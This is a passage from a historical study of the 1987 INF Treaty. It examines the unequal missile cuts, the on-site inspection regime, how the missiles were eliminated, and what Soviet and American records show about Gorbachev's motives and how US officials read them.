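In the shorter-range class, the Soviet Union had 387 missiles deployed and 539 in storage. The United States had none deployed, and nearly all its Pershing IAs were in a depot in Colorado, along with one launcher.

The size of the Soviet stock may have surprised the Americans. In the week of the summit, the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* still listed about 20 SS-23s and 110 to 120 SS-12s, while Moscow declared a combined 926. The newspaper's total is close to the 135 that would have remained under the freeze Moscow offered at Reykjavik. Its figures probably covered only launchers, which satellites could find, and not the reloads in depots. If American negotiators were working from similar numbers, they did not know how large a Soviet cut they were asking for.

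The table sets out the main counts. The figures for deployed forces are those of 1 November 1987.

| What is counted | Soviet Union | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 | 2.2 |
| Intermediate-range missiles destroyed | 889 | 677 | 1.3 |
| Shorter-range missiles destroyed | 957 | 169 | 5.7 |
| Deployed intermediate-range missiles | 470 | 429 | 1.1 |
| All deployed missiles | 857 | 429 | 2.0 |
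| Warheads on deployed intermediate-range missiles | 1,280 | 429 | 3.0 |
| Warheads on all deployed missiles | 1,667 | 429 | 3.9 |
| Warheads that all destroyed missiles could carry | 3,154 | 846 | 3.7 |

The Soviet cut looks much larger when counted in warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and every other missile in the treaty carried one. The negotiators also counted warheads when they needed an equal limit. Article IV in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* limited each side, after 29 months, to deployed launchers for 171 intermediate-range warheads, which for Moscow meant 57 SS-20 launchers.

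Article IV also barred each side from having, by the same date, a larger share of ballistic missiles among its intermediate-range missiles than it had in November 1987. The Soviet missiles covered by this rule were all ballistic, so in practice it constrained only the United States, which could not scrap its cruise missiles first and keep all its Pershing IIs to the end.

The cuts were small relative to each side's whole arsenal. The treaty's lists cover only the banned missiles, and neither government published the size of its stockpile in 1987, but commonly cited later estimates are a little over 23,000 American warheads and around 40,000 Soviet ones. By those estimates, the deployed missiles carried about 4 per cent of the Soviet stockpile and about 2 per cent of the American. The Soviet estimate is rough, but Moscow's proportional cut would still be the larger one unless its stockpile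 had been nearly four times the size of the American one.

### What the counts leave out

An American missile in West Germany and a Soviet missile in Belarus counted equally in the totals, but they threatened different territory. The Pershing IIs and GLCMs in Europe could reach the Soviet Union. The SS-20 could not reach the United States, except for Alaska, which the State Department notes was within range of the bases in the eastern Soviet Union. The treaty therefore removed 429 deployed missiles that could strike the Soviet homeland from nearby, including 120 Pershing IIs that could reach it within minutes. It removed almost no threat to the American homeland, so the security Washington gained was mostly for its allies in Europe and Asia.

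The National Security Archive gives this as the reason the Soviet military supported the treaty, although many officers objected to including the shorter-range missiles. It also helps explain why Moscow accepted an exchange in 1987 that it had refused in 1981. In 1981 it was still possible that the Pershing IIs would never arrive, but by 1987 they were in place, and giving up the SS-20s would remove them. This is also the best argument that NATO's deployments worked.

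Each side kept other ways of hitting the same targets. The treaty did not cover missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, so the Soviet Union could still aim some of these at Western Europe. Gottemoeller (2007) notes in *Looking Back* that air-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles also remained. Giving up the GLCM meant that the United States could no longer launch this missile from vehicles on land, but the navy kept its own version. American nuclear bombs for aircraft stayed in Europe, and Gottemoeller cites estimates that about 480 were there twenty years later.

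The treaty also did not count allies' missiles. Britain and France kept missiles that could reach Soviet cities, although Moscow had spent years trying to have them counted. Moscow had supplied some SS-23s to Warsaw Pact armies, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported on these to Congress in 1991.

The treaty also did not require either side to destroy any nuclear explosives. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed the owner to remove the "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements" before a missile reached the place of destruction. The terms that the Soviets had accepted for the German Pershings thus applied to every missile in the treaty. The two governments had to crush the front sections of deployed missiles, but they could store the nuclear devices or use the material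 in other weapons. The warhead figures in the table therefore show how many warheads lost their missiles, but the stockpiles need not have shrunk.

Gottemoeller argues that a negotiated outcome need not be symmetrical as long as each side sees a gain for its own security. In her view, Moscow partly achieved its old goal of removing nuclear weapons from NATO Europe, while NATO got rid of a class of very accurate missiles aimed at its members. Her argument is persuasive for the intermediate-range missiles, because Moscow could cover most of the SS-20's targets with other weapons, while the treaty left Washington without any land-based missile in Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

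That argument is less persuasive for the shorter-range missiles. Moscow dismantled a deployed force of 387 and in return got mainly promises about missiles the Americans had in storage or had not yet built, so Soviet critics had a real grievance. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev raised the imbalance himself at the Politburo meeting of 9 July 1987 and said that even disproportionate cuts were justified if they cleared Europe of nuclear weapons.

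The bargain was very unequal in the number of missiles but much less unequal in its effect on security. The gap of 1,000 missiles is therefore weak evidence of either desperation or goodwill in Moscow, since even a Soviet government in no difficulty might have accepted it to get rid of the Pershing II.

### How the two sides checked each other

According to Harahan, American governments had been proposing on-site inspection in arms control talks for more than thirty years, but very few agreements had included it. One exception was the Stockholm Document of 1986, which allowed small teams to observe large military exercises. Its 35 signatories carried out five such inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed the two superpowers more than 340 inspections in its first year.

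Moscow had agreed in principle at Reykjavik to intrusive inspection. In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place", and according to the National Security Archive the Soviets surprised them by accepting. In April Gorbachev offered Shultz a system that went further than Washington would accept. Washington then gave up "anytime, anywhere" inspections to keep Soviet inspectors out of its own plants, so inspectors could visit only sites each side had declared.

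This is better evidence about Soviet intentions than the number of missiles. A government that planned to hide SS-20s would have had little reason to ask for more inspection than its adversary wanted. Gorbachev may have guessed that American industry would object, in which case the offer cost him nothing. But even the reduced system opened far more of the Soviet side than of the American: 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, compared with 31 in the United States and Western Europe. For a state as secretive as the Soviet Union, that was a considerable change. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification had become a symbol of growing trust. (Whether trust has to come before inspection is a question for comparative studies.)

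The system began with an exchange of data, in which each government listed the number of missiles and launchers at every base, depot, factory and test range, with map coordinates, and gave the dimensions and weight of each type. Each government had to update its lists within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988 and every six months after that. It also had to announce in advance when it would destroy missiles and report when it moved them.

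Inspectors then checked the lists in the baseline inspections of July and August 1988. Teams of ten landed at a fixed point of entry, such as Moscow or Frankfurt. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has also published, they announced their chosen site between four and 48 hours after arriving. They could weigh and measure what they found there, and escorts from the host country stayed with them throughout.

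After the baseline period, each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors could visit declared sites and sites that had closed, to check that no missiles had come back. These inspections did not cover missile factories. Separate teams visited each base as it closed and watched the missiles being destroyed.

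The plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals region, had assembled both the SS-20 and the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside, so Moscow could have kept making the banned SS-20 under cover of the SS-25. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live at the factory gate for up to 13 years and check what came out. The United States had no comparable production line, but for reciprocity, Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

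The most serious dispute Harahan records at the two factories concerned an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which the Americans had installed at Votkinsk to look inside the canisters. In March 1990, Soviet officials who were still objecting to its operating procedures sent three railcars with missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The American site commander declared this a denial of treaty rights, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries spent five days at the factory working out new procedures, and the machine was in use by the end of the month.

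Each side relied on satellites to monitor everything outside the declared sites, and the treaty forbade interference with them. Up to six times a year, either side could also ask the other to open the roofs of the garages at a base for mobile intercontinental missiles and display the missiles. The other side had six hours to comply and had to keep the missiles in view until twelve hours after receiving the request. This provision was meant to show that no SS-20s were hidden among the SS-25s.

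These measures could still have missed an SS-20 hidden in an undeclared barn. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," Shultz told the Senate. But a complete ban was easier to check than a ceiling, as Gottemoeller notes. Under the Reykjavik terms, inspectors who found an SS-20 in Siberia would have had to work out whether Moscow was allowed to keep it, whereas under the global zero any SS-20 was a violation once the three-year elimination period ended. The treaty also banned flight tests, so a hidden force would have become less reliable with age.

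### The destruction of the missiles

The Soviet Union began destroying its missiles on 22 July 1988, when it blew up an SS-20 at the Kapustin Yar test range. The United States followed on 8 September at an army ammunition plant in Texas, where Vice President George Bush and a Soviet team watched the rocket motors of the first Pershing IAs burn.

The elimination protocol specified how to destroy each type of weapon. Workers cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They burned or exploded the solid-fuel missiles and crushed what was left. Soldiers stripped the launching gear from the SS-20's vehicles and sawed at least 78 centimetres off the back of each chassis.

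Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months, and the Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from two bases in Siberia. The protocol prohibited the launching side from collecting test data from these launches or using the missiles as targets for interceptors.

The Soviet Union destroyed its missiles faster than the United States did. By the end of the second year, it had destroyed 1,646, or 89 per cent of its total, while the United States had destroyed 495, or 59 per cent. This was partly because shorter-range missiles, which made up half of the Soviet total, had to be destroyed within 18 months. The Soviet Union finished destroying its SS-12s in July 1989 and its SS-23s that October, a month before the deadline. Its 200 missiles remaining at the end of the second year were all SS-20s and could carry 600 warheads, while the 351 remaining American missiles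 could carry 351.

The Soviet inspectors seem to have treated discrepancies calmly. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted Soviet teams at the Arizona air base where the Americans cut up their cruise missiles, told Harahan's agency about canisters that were 20 inches shorter than in the official photographs. The inspectors asked why, listened to the explanation and did not accuse anyone of cheating. When some training missiles did not match one another, the inspectors recorded the differences in their report without calling them a treaty problem.

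The United States eliminated its last GLCM on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May. The Soviet Union eliminated its last SS-20s on 11 May according to the State Department, or 12 May according to Harahan. On 28 May, four days before the deadline, American inspectors certified that the last SS-20 launchers and transport vehicles had been eliminated. The Soviet Union dissolved seven months later. Russia and other successor states took over its obligations, and inspections continued until the treaty's 13-year inspection period ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When the United States confronted Russia in 2013 over the new cruise missile that eventually led to the end of the treaty, neither country had had the right to inspect the other's sites under the treaty for twelve years.

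## Soviet records: why Moscow dropped the SDI condition and accepted unequal cuts

Gorbachev and his colleagues discussed most of the INF concessions in private before making them, and historians can now read some of what they said and wrote. These records are better evidence of motive than the missile counts because they were not meant for the Americans. But Gorbachev had to win over colleagues and generals who might have objected, so an adviser may have given the Politburo the arguments he expected to persuade it rather than the ones that had persuaded him.

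### How the records came about

The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, formally made the decisions. Historians know many of its sessions mainly from notes by Gorbachev's aides, especially Anatoly Chernyaev, who shared Gorbachev's views and wrote down what he thought important. The party also kept official working records, and the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* reproduces one from 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik. When that session opened, the members already had the transcripts of Gorbachev's talks with Reagan and a draft resolution. If other sessions worked the same way, a few people prepared the decision before the speeches began, so the speeches may reveal little about how it was made.

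Public statements are even less helpful. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF 'Hearings'* reports that three senior leaders defended the treaty against unidentified critics at televised hearings of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, in February 1988. Party members in the General Staff's treaty department had in fact met on 29 December 1987 to complain about the concessions and about how little the political leaders had consulted them. The department's head, General Chervov, had suggested the global double zero to Glitman over lunch in June. In February 1988, five senior officials sent Gorbachev a mostly reassuring report on the department's meeting.

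### Yakovlev's memorandum

The case for delinking reached Gorbachev partly through American visitors. A group from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy organisation in New York, visited Moscow from 2 to 6 February 1987. It included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, and a former defence secretary, Harold Brown. Marshal Akhromeyev told them that Moscow was willing to move, but only on the whole package. He doubted the Geneva talks would make progress in Reagan's last two years. The visitors answered that the package made progress impossible and that the two sides should negotiate each issue separately.

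Alexander Yakovlev, a Central Committee secretary and one of Gorbachev's closest allies, also met the group. On 25 February he sent Gorbachev a long memorandum about what the visitors had said. The National Security Archive (2005) first dated it to about December 1986, which cannot be right because the memorandum discusses a February visit. Yakovlev recommended untying the package. He argued that doing so would not weaken Soviet security and that an INF agreement would remove a serious threat.

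But Yakovlev's main argument was about American politics, which surprised the editors at the National Security Archive. The Republican right was strong, and an election was coming. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened him. If Gorbachev still hoped to sign a treaty with Reagan halving strategic weapons, he would soon have to sign a separate INF treaty first.

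Yakovlev also wanted to move quickly because of European opinion. The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and was about to resume, with the first test planned for 26 February. He expected the tests to damage the reputation of Gorbachev's reform programme, perestroika, in Europe, and thought a major new initiative would make up for it.

He also predicted that the Americans would see the step as a sign of excessive eagerness for an agreement, but said they already saw everything Moscow did that way. This argument is only half convincing. If American officials were going to see eagerness whatever Moscow did, the fear of looking eager was no reason to hold back, but another concession could still make them more certain of Moscow's eagerness and less willing to offer anything for the next one. Washington offered nothing in return for the delinking.

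The memorandum gives the tactical reading some support. Yakovlev wrote about timing and publicity, and his concern for European opinion was what an American who thought Moscow wanted to divide NATO would have expected. However, he was using these tactics to get a much larger cut in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's plans also suggest a larger aim. In May 1987 he dictated to Chernyaev a draft for his first private talk with Reagan in Washington, which went well beyond INF to strategic, chemical and conventional weapons and to the wars in Afghanistan and the Middle East. He would hardly have needed so full an agenda if he had only wanted to gain time. But the delinking did not lead to a strategic treaty with Reagan before he left office.

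### The Politburo session of 26 February

The Politburo met the next day. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when Moscow deployed the SS-20s, formally proposed untying the package. According to the National Security Archive, the leaders had probably settled this beforehand in the Walnut Room, where they gathered before sessions. If so, they may have chosen Gromyko to reassure the conservatives, since nobody could accuse him of being soft on the Americans.

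Gorbachev argued strongly for the proposal. He complained that Washington had retreated from its positions at Reykjavik and that the Geneva talks were stuck. He wanted to invite Shultz to Moscow, finish the INF agreement quickly and then move on to strategic weapons. He also remarked that Moscow needed the SS-20s to delay SDI, which was the reasoning behind the package. But Reagan had refused that exchange at Reykjavik, and Gorbachev went on to conclude that Moscow should untie the package.

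Shevardnadze spoke about timing and, like Yakovlev, wanted to regain the European public's trust after the nuclear tests, the first of which took place that same day. Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, and Marshal Sokolov, the defence minister, also supported the proposal, although within months Sokolov was attacking the loss of the Oka.

Every member present spoke in favour, but this is weak evidence of how they felt. Savranskaya and Blanton, drawing on an interview with General Anatoly Gribkov, write that the military saw the delinking as caving in to Reagan, and that at first nobody wanted to oppose the General Secretary openly. Akhromeyev had defended the package to the American visitors only three weeks earlier. Either he did not know that his leaders were reconsidering it, or he was still bargaining on their behalf.

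### Why SDI no longer stood in the way

In March 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI", but then let the Reykjavik summit fail over it. Savranskaya and Blanton believe his fear had faded by early 1987, partly because two summits had made him trust the Americans more and partly because of what Soviet physicists told him. Evgeny Velikhov, a leading science adviser, and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, did not believe the system could work.

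Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, reached the same practical conclusion as Yakovlev. At an international forum in Moscow early in 1987, he called for quick progress on arms control, even if that meant a separate INF agreement. He privately told two American scientists that Moscow should stop treating SDI as the main obstacle. The journalist Frances FitzGerald credits his speech with "breaking the spell" of the package. Savranskaya and Blanton think Gorbachev's internal papers point to other people, and give more weight to Yakovlev's memorandum.

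Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that most histories of SDI have relied almost entirely on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* instead uses the papers of Vitaly Kataev, the Central Committee official who kept the note on the Oka's range. Soon after Reagan announced SDI in 1983, Velikhov chaired an official commission on it, which concluded that the Americans were unlikely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Soviet engineers had some experience of the difficulties, having ended a laser programme in 1978 that could not perform well enough to destroy warheads.

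The Soviet defence industry nevertheless saw SDI as a chance to win money for its own projects. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, one for defences on the ground and one for weapons in space. They included Skif, a satellite intended eventually to destroy other satellites with a laser. By early 1987 the project had become an embarrassment, since Gorbachev was asking the Americans to keep weapons out of space. In February, the month Moscow dropped the SDI condition, officials cancelled all of the first test spacecraft's experiments that could look like weapons tests. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit in May, and work on the next one had stopped by September.

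Podvig suggests that Soviet leaders had wanted limits on SDI partly to control their own defence industry, whose requests they could not easily refuse while the Americans were building a missile shield. If he is right, the demand was only partly a response to the American threat, and it became less urgent as Soviet projects like Skif lost political support.

Meanwhile, the Soviet military and defence industry worked on cheaper ways to defeat a shield. On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked them for proposals. Their plans relied mostly on proven technology. A missile could burn its engines for a shorter time, leaving the defence less time to hit it on the way up. It could rotate so that a laser would not heat one spot for long, or release decoys to confuse the defence. Designers also studied a missile that would divide into as many as ten parts while its engines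 were still burning, so that the defence would have to hit them all. Other weapons would attack the shield's satellites directly. Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions without first stopping SDI.

The dates of the Soviet plans to counter SDI fit the talks on strategic weapons better than they fit INF. The defence industry and the military presented the plans in July 1987, five months after Gorbachev had dropped the SDI condition for an INF treaty, although some of the projects had begun by 1984. He also needed countermeasures much less for an INF treaty, because SDI threatened Soviet retaliation against the American mainland, which the SS-20 could not reach. Removing the Pershing IIs would make SDI somewhat less dangerous, because the Americans could no longer combine a surprise strike from Europe with a shield against the Soviet missiles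 that survived it.

Gorbachev could therefore delink INF even if he still feared SDI, and he probably still feared it. In September 1987 he wrote to Reagan about the danger of offensive weapons in space. The National Security Archive says the letter reflected his fear of a "Hitler-style blitzkrieg from space". In October he was still trying to get Shultz to accept limits on SDI testing as part of a strategic treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton probably overstate how far the fear had faded, but they are right that it no longer prevented a separate INF treaty.

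### The argument for unequal cuts

Gorbachev could have dropped the SDI condition without agreeing to destroy more missiles than the Americans. Soviet negotiators had long insisted on numerical equality, especially in reductions, but he had begun to question this before Reykjavik. National Review reprinted an extract from Der Spiegel in which he tells the Politburo on 8 October 1986 that "we can no longer treat our security from a purely arithmetical standpoint". He said Moscow would have to make concessions on medium-range missiles to get a breakthrough. Gromyko replied that "we cannot just flip-flop 180 degrees", but also called the deployment of the SS-20 a major error. The exact words are uncertain because they reached English readers through a German magazine, but the main positions are clear.

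On 9 July 1987, Gorbachev presented the global double zero to the Politburo. The Soviet military objected to the disproportionate cuts, but he defended them as a way to clear Europe of nuclear weapons. He also called for a "third zero" that would eliminate tactical nuclear weapons, the shortest-range type, in Europe. He gave a more practical reason for including missiles such as the Oka, saying this would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IB, the proposed conversion of the Pershing II.

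The practical argument may have been meant for the military, since an officer who had no interest in a nuclear-free Europe could still want to keep the Pershing IB out of West Germany. The July record is also weaker evidence of Gorbachev's reasons than the discussion before Reykjavik, because by July he was defending a concession he had already made to Shultz in April.

Some Soviet officers had doubted the value of nuclear weapons in Europe long before Gorbachev. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 that tested the official plans for a war against NATO, in which Soviet and allied troops would advance 150 kilometres a day. The studies found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s the planners had concluded that nuclear war would cancel the Warsaw Pact's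 advantage in conventional forces. They could not say so publicly, because party doctrine required that socialism win any war with capitalism.

These findings help explain the unequal cuts, since the SS-20s were of little use for winning a war. They also suggest a less generous motive, because the Warsaw Pact had larger armies and stood to gain from removing nuclear weapons from Europe. Western governments therefore had reason to worry about the "third zero", because NATO relied on tactical nuclear weapons to offset those armies.

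However, the Politburo was also starting to discuss the armies. *Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987* records a debate on whether to admit that the Soviet side had more troops in central Europe than NATO. The notes include the admission that "we were cunning for 13 years" at the long-running Vienna talks on those forces. Akhromeyev wanted to acknowledge the imbalance openly and find a solution to it. Margaret Thatcher had told Gorbachev in Moscow that spring that Soviet forces frightened West Europeans, who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Gorbachev reminded his colleagues of this at the session and returned to it repeatedly in later discussions of military doctrine.

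This is some of the best evidence that his ideas had changed, because he treated Western fear as a real consequence of Soviet policy rather than dismissing it as propaganda. But he gave the Politburo a second reason at the same session. According to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, he argued that the Western powers wanted Moscow to continue its existing policies because these would lead to "exhaustion".

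### Economic decline, changed ideas and American pressure

Scholars disagree about which of these reasons mattered most. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat, and that even conservatives accepted it because they had no affordable alternative. Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo in October 1986 support this argument. He said that the arms race was "overloading our economy" and that, if the West forced another one on the Soviet Union, "we will be finished". Ligachev and Sokolov's support in February 1987 is also consistent with the argument, although few Politburo members would have contradicted Gorbachev anyway.

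Economic decline helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, but not why he began with INF or why he acted in February 1987. Scrapping INF missiles was a poor way to save money, because the Soviet Union had already paid for most of them and the Oka in particular was expensive to destroy. Podvig finds that moving resources from the military to the civilian economy did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988. The economy also cannot have changed much between October 1986, when Gorbachev insisted on the package, and February 1987, when he dropped it. In those four months, the Reykjavik summit failed, Iran-Contra weakened Reagan, and Moscow decided to resume nuclear tests.

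Robert English and Matthew Evangelista give more weight to ideas. English traces Gorbachev's "new thinking" to Soviet intellectuals who had come to see their country as part of the wider European world. Evangelista emphasises scientists, including Velikhov, who worked with Western colleagues and brought their arguments to Soviet leaders. On this view, another leader could have responded to the same decline by hardening his position. Soviet leaders had done so before 1985. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime ambassador in Washington, recalled that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and that Moscow had prepared for a long confrontation, offering nothing new.

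Changed ideas about security best explain Gorbachev's willingness to accept unequal cuts, but they explain less well how he and his allies argued about delinking. Yakovlev was as committed to the new thinking as anyone, yet when he wrote about delinking he focused mostly on American politics. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues that they could expect nothing constructive from the Reagan administration and had to "score propaganda points" for the time being. Yakovlev may have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade sceptics. Gorbachev seems to have changed his mind about security while still wanting to outmanoeuvre the other side.

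The third explanation is American pressure, by which its supporters usually mean SDI. Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) presents Reagan's policies as a deliberate strategy that hastened the Soviet collapse. Gerold Yonas, the first chief scientist of SDI, claims more modestly in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the programme played some role in ending the Cold War. Podvig concludes that SDI mostly hindered disarmament. The Soviet programmes that followed it included few new projects, and most of those never got beyond research on paper, so he thinks they probably did not measurably strain the economy. SDI also encouraged Moscow to improve its missiles and strengthened the officials who wanted the arms race to continue.

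Gorbachev's remark about being "finished" shows that he feared another arms race, and Podvig's low estimate of the cost does not prove that Gorbachev expected it to be low in October 1986. But if SDI had forced him to concede, he would have had good reason to demand limits on it in return, as he did at Reykjavik. Four months later he dropped that demand, although the programme continued.

The evidence that NATO's missiles in Europe put pressure on Moscow is much stronger than the evidence for SDI. Yakovlev counted the removal of a serious threat among the benefits of an INF agreement, and Gorbachev used the Pershing IB to justify the loss of the shorter-range missiles. Gromyko's regret over the SS-20 also makes most sense if he blamed it for bringing the American missiles to Europe. Reagan had been offering to trade those missiles away since 1981, but he would not bargain over SDI at all.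 Gorbachev could therefore get the Pershing II removed by signing a separate INF treaty, while SDI was only a reason to delay one.

The General Staff's archives remain closed. They would show how much its officers valued the removal of the Pershings, and whether they had advised Gorbachev that the SS-20s were expendable. Warsaw Pact files from Eastern Europe fill only part of the gap, and the rest of the evidence on the military's views comes mainly from memoirs and interviews. Most of those date from after the Soviet collapse, when officers had good reason to say they had opposed the concessions.

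## United States government records: how officials read the concessions

American officials seldom wrote down why they thought Gorbachev was conceding. Most of their papers from 1987 deal with what the United States should demand or refuse, so historians have to infer the officials' beliefs from a few memoranda and some remarks in meetings. Part of the evidence is also still secret. The State Department's volume of documents on the INF negotiations was awaiting clearance in May 2026, according to the Office of the Historian's list of volumes, *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)*. The volume on SDI came out only in August 2025, according to Wilson's *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (2025).

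Memoirs supply some of what the records leave out, but they are a poor guide to what officials believed at the time. George Shultz and Jack Matlock, the ambassador in Moscow, are known for believing early on that Gorbachev was sincere, largely because of books they published after the Soviet collapse, when that belief looked wise. Shultz was more guarded in the meetings of 1987.

### Before Moscow dropped the SDI condition

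In mid-1986 the National Security Council staff prepared talking points for John Poindexter, the national security adviser, to use with Reagan. The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council* describes the American position as "very strong" and advises exploiting it "subtly but effectively" to lock Moscow into agreements that protected American interests. This is a mild version of the weakness reading. The staff wanted to use Soviet difficulties to get a treaty soon, whereas someone more convinced of Soviet weakness would have waited for better terms.

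Reagan's own guidance that June was friendlier. After a planning meeting on the 12th, Poindexter recorded that the president wanted his officials to take the latest Soviet proposals in Geneva seriously and develop counter-proposals, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The guidance covered only the Geneva talks. That month Moscow also proposed cutting conventional forces in Europe by 25 per cent, and the National Security Archive reports that Marshal Akhromeyev complained to his American visitors in February 1987 that nobody had replied to the offer.

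Caspar Weinberger thought pressure, and SDI in particular, explained Soviet behaviour. At a meeting of Reagan's senior advisers on 3 February 1987, he suggested that SDI might be all that was keeping the Soviets at the negotiating table (Office of the Historian, *Minutes of a Meeting*). If he was right, trading SDI away would remove the reason for Soviet concessions. Gorbachev dropped the SDI condition for an INF agreement later that month, and Weinberger could take this as proof that firmness worked. However, his view could have explained a refusal equally well, as a sign of how much the Soviets feared the programme.

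Two weeks after that meeting, and eleven days before the delinking, Reagan set out his complaints in a directive on Soviet violations of earlier agreements. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he called the Reykjavik package "a major step backward" that had "killing" SDI as its focus. He listed breaches of several treaties, including a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that he considered a violation of the ABM Treaty. He also recalled the standards he had set in 1985 for judging Moscow, which were that it show restraint, correct its violations, reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously. On 28 February Gorbachev reversed the "step backward" on INF. That met part of the last standard and none of the others, so even an official who applied Reagan's criteria fairly had reason to stay wary.

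In April Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Poindexter, sent Reagan a memorandum praising the administration's four-part agenda of arms reductions, regional conflicts, human rights and contacts between the two countries. He wrote that the agenda was "steady, but flexible" and could deal with both good and bad developments in Soviet behaviour. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* notes that Fritz Ermarth, the senior Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, drafted the memorandum. Officials who disagreed about Gorbachev's motives could all work from such an agenda, so they rarely had to settle the disagreement.

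### Gates's memorandum of 24 November

Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, did commit himself to an interpretation, in a four-page memorandum he wrote to Reagan on 24 November 1987, two weeks before the treaty was signed. The memorandum is now available online as Gates's *Gorbachev's Gameplan* (2018). Gates had run the agency for several months that year, while its director, William Casey, was ill and until William Webster was confirmed as director.

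Gates thought Soviet leaders agreed on the need to modernise the economy, but mainly to make the Soviet Union more powerful, and he compared their purpose to that of Peter the Great. He believed that because modernisation would take a long time, Moscow wanted a prolonged breathing space, with access to Western trade and technology and without a costly new military competition. He acknowledged that much was changing in Soviet politics and diplomacy, but he saw no fundamental change in how the party governed or in what it wanted abroad. He expected a "further increase" in Soviet military power once the economy recovered.

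The INF Treaty fitted this account easily. Gates described it as a trade in which Moscow gave up "a modest military capability" for political gain. If the treaty helped persuade Western voters that the danger was passing, they would be less willing to pay for new weapons, and Moscow would get its breathing space by giving up some missiles it could do without.

The memorandum combines the weakness and tactical readings, using economic weakness to explain why Moscow conceded and the tactical reading to explain what it meant to do afterwards. This is plausible, but it makes it very hard to count any concession as evidence of good intentions. A small concession would be too minor to prove anything, and a large one would be taken as a sign of how badly Moscow needed the respite. An official who reasoned this way would have to name in advance some Soviet act that would change his mind, such as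 a large cut in the forces best suited to attacking Western Europe.

According to the headnote to the published memorandum, Gates "reads Gorbachev almost completely wrong". This seems too harsh. Gorbachev had himself told the Politburo that another arms race would finish the Soviet Union, and Yakovlev had recommended delinking partly for its effect on European opinion. "Modest" also fairly described the SS-20s' military value, since other Soviet missiles could reach most of the same targets, although Soviet officers would not have described the Oka that way. Gates was mainly wrong about why Gorbachev wanted the respite. He could not read the Politburo notes from that May, in which Gorbachev treated West European fear of Soviet forces as a real result of Soviet policy. Gates's prediction of a later build-up was never properly tested, because the economy did not recover and the Soviet Union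 dissolved four years later.

Some CIA analysts had drawn a different conclusion from the same economic facts. In 1986 the agency's Soviet office tried to record a dissent from an intelligence estimate that projected large new deployments of strategic missiles over the next decade. The analysts argued that Gorbachev could not both pay for those missiles and revive the economy. They thought economic weakness would restrain Soviet forces for years, whatever Gorbachev ultimately wanted. Gates was looking further ahead, to an economic recovery, though neither he nor the analysts could say when it would come.

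His memorandum reached the president. Ermarth passed it to Colin Powell, who had become national security adviser when Carlucci replaced Weinberger as defence secretary in November. Powell sent it to Reagan on 4 December with a recommendation that he read it, which Reagan approved, according to the source notes published by the Office of the Historian. By then the negotiators had all but finished the treaty, so the memorandum could influence only how Reagan understood the treaty he signed on 8 December.

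### Dinner with the KGB

On the evening of 4 December, Gates and Powell had dinner at a Washington restaurant with Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence branch, and the Soviet ambassador. An American draft record in the Reagan Library's *US-Soviet Summit November 1987* shows how much the Soviet side worried about being seen as weak. Kryuchkov told Gates he hoped the CIA was not describing the Soviet Union to American leaders as a weak, poor country that could be pushed around. Gates assured him that Washington understood Soviet strength. The reply was tactful but not dishonest, since Gates thought the Soviet armed forces were formidable even though he thought the economy was weak.

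Kryuchkov also volunteered, as a "secret", that economic reform was going much more slowly than Soviet leaders had expected. When Powell complained that Moscow had not supplied the promised photographs of the SS-20 and SS-25, Kryuchkov replied that supplying them was "impossible". Either remark could have supported a sceptic's view.

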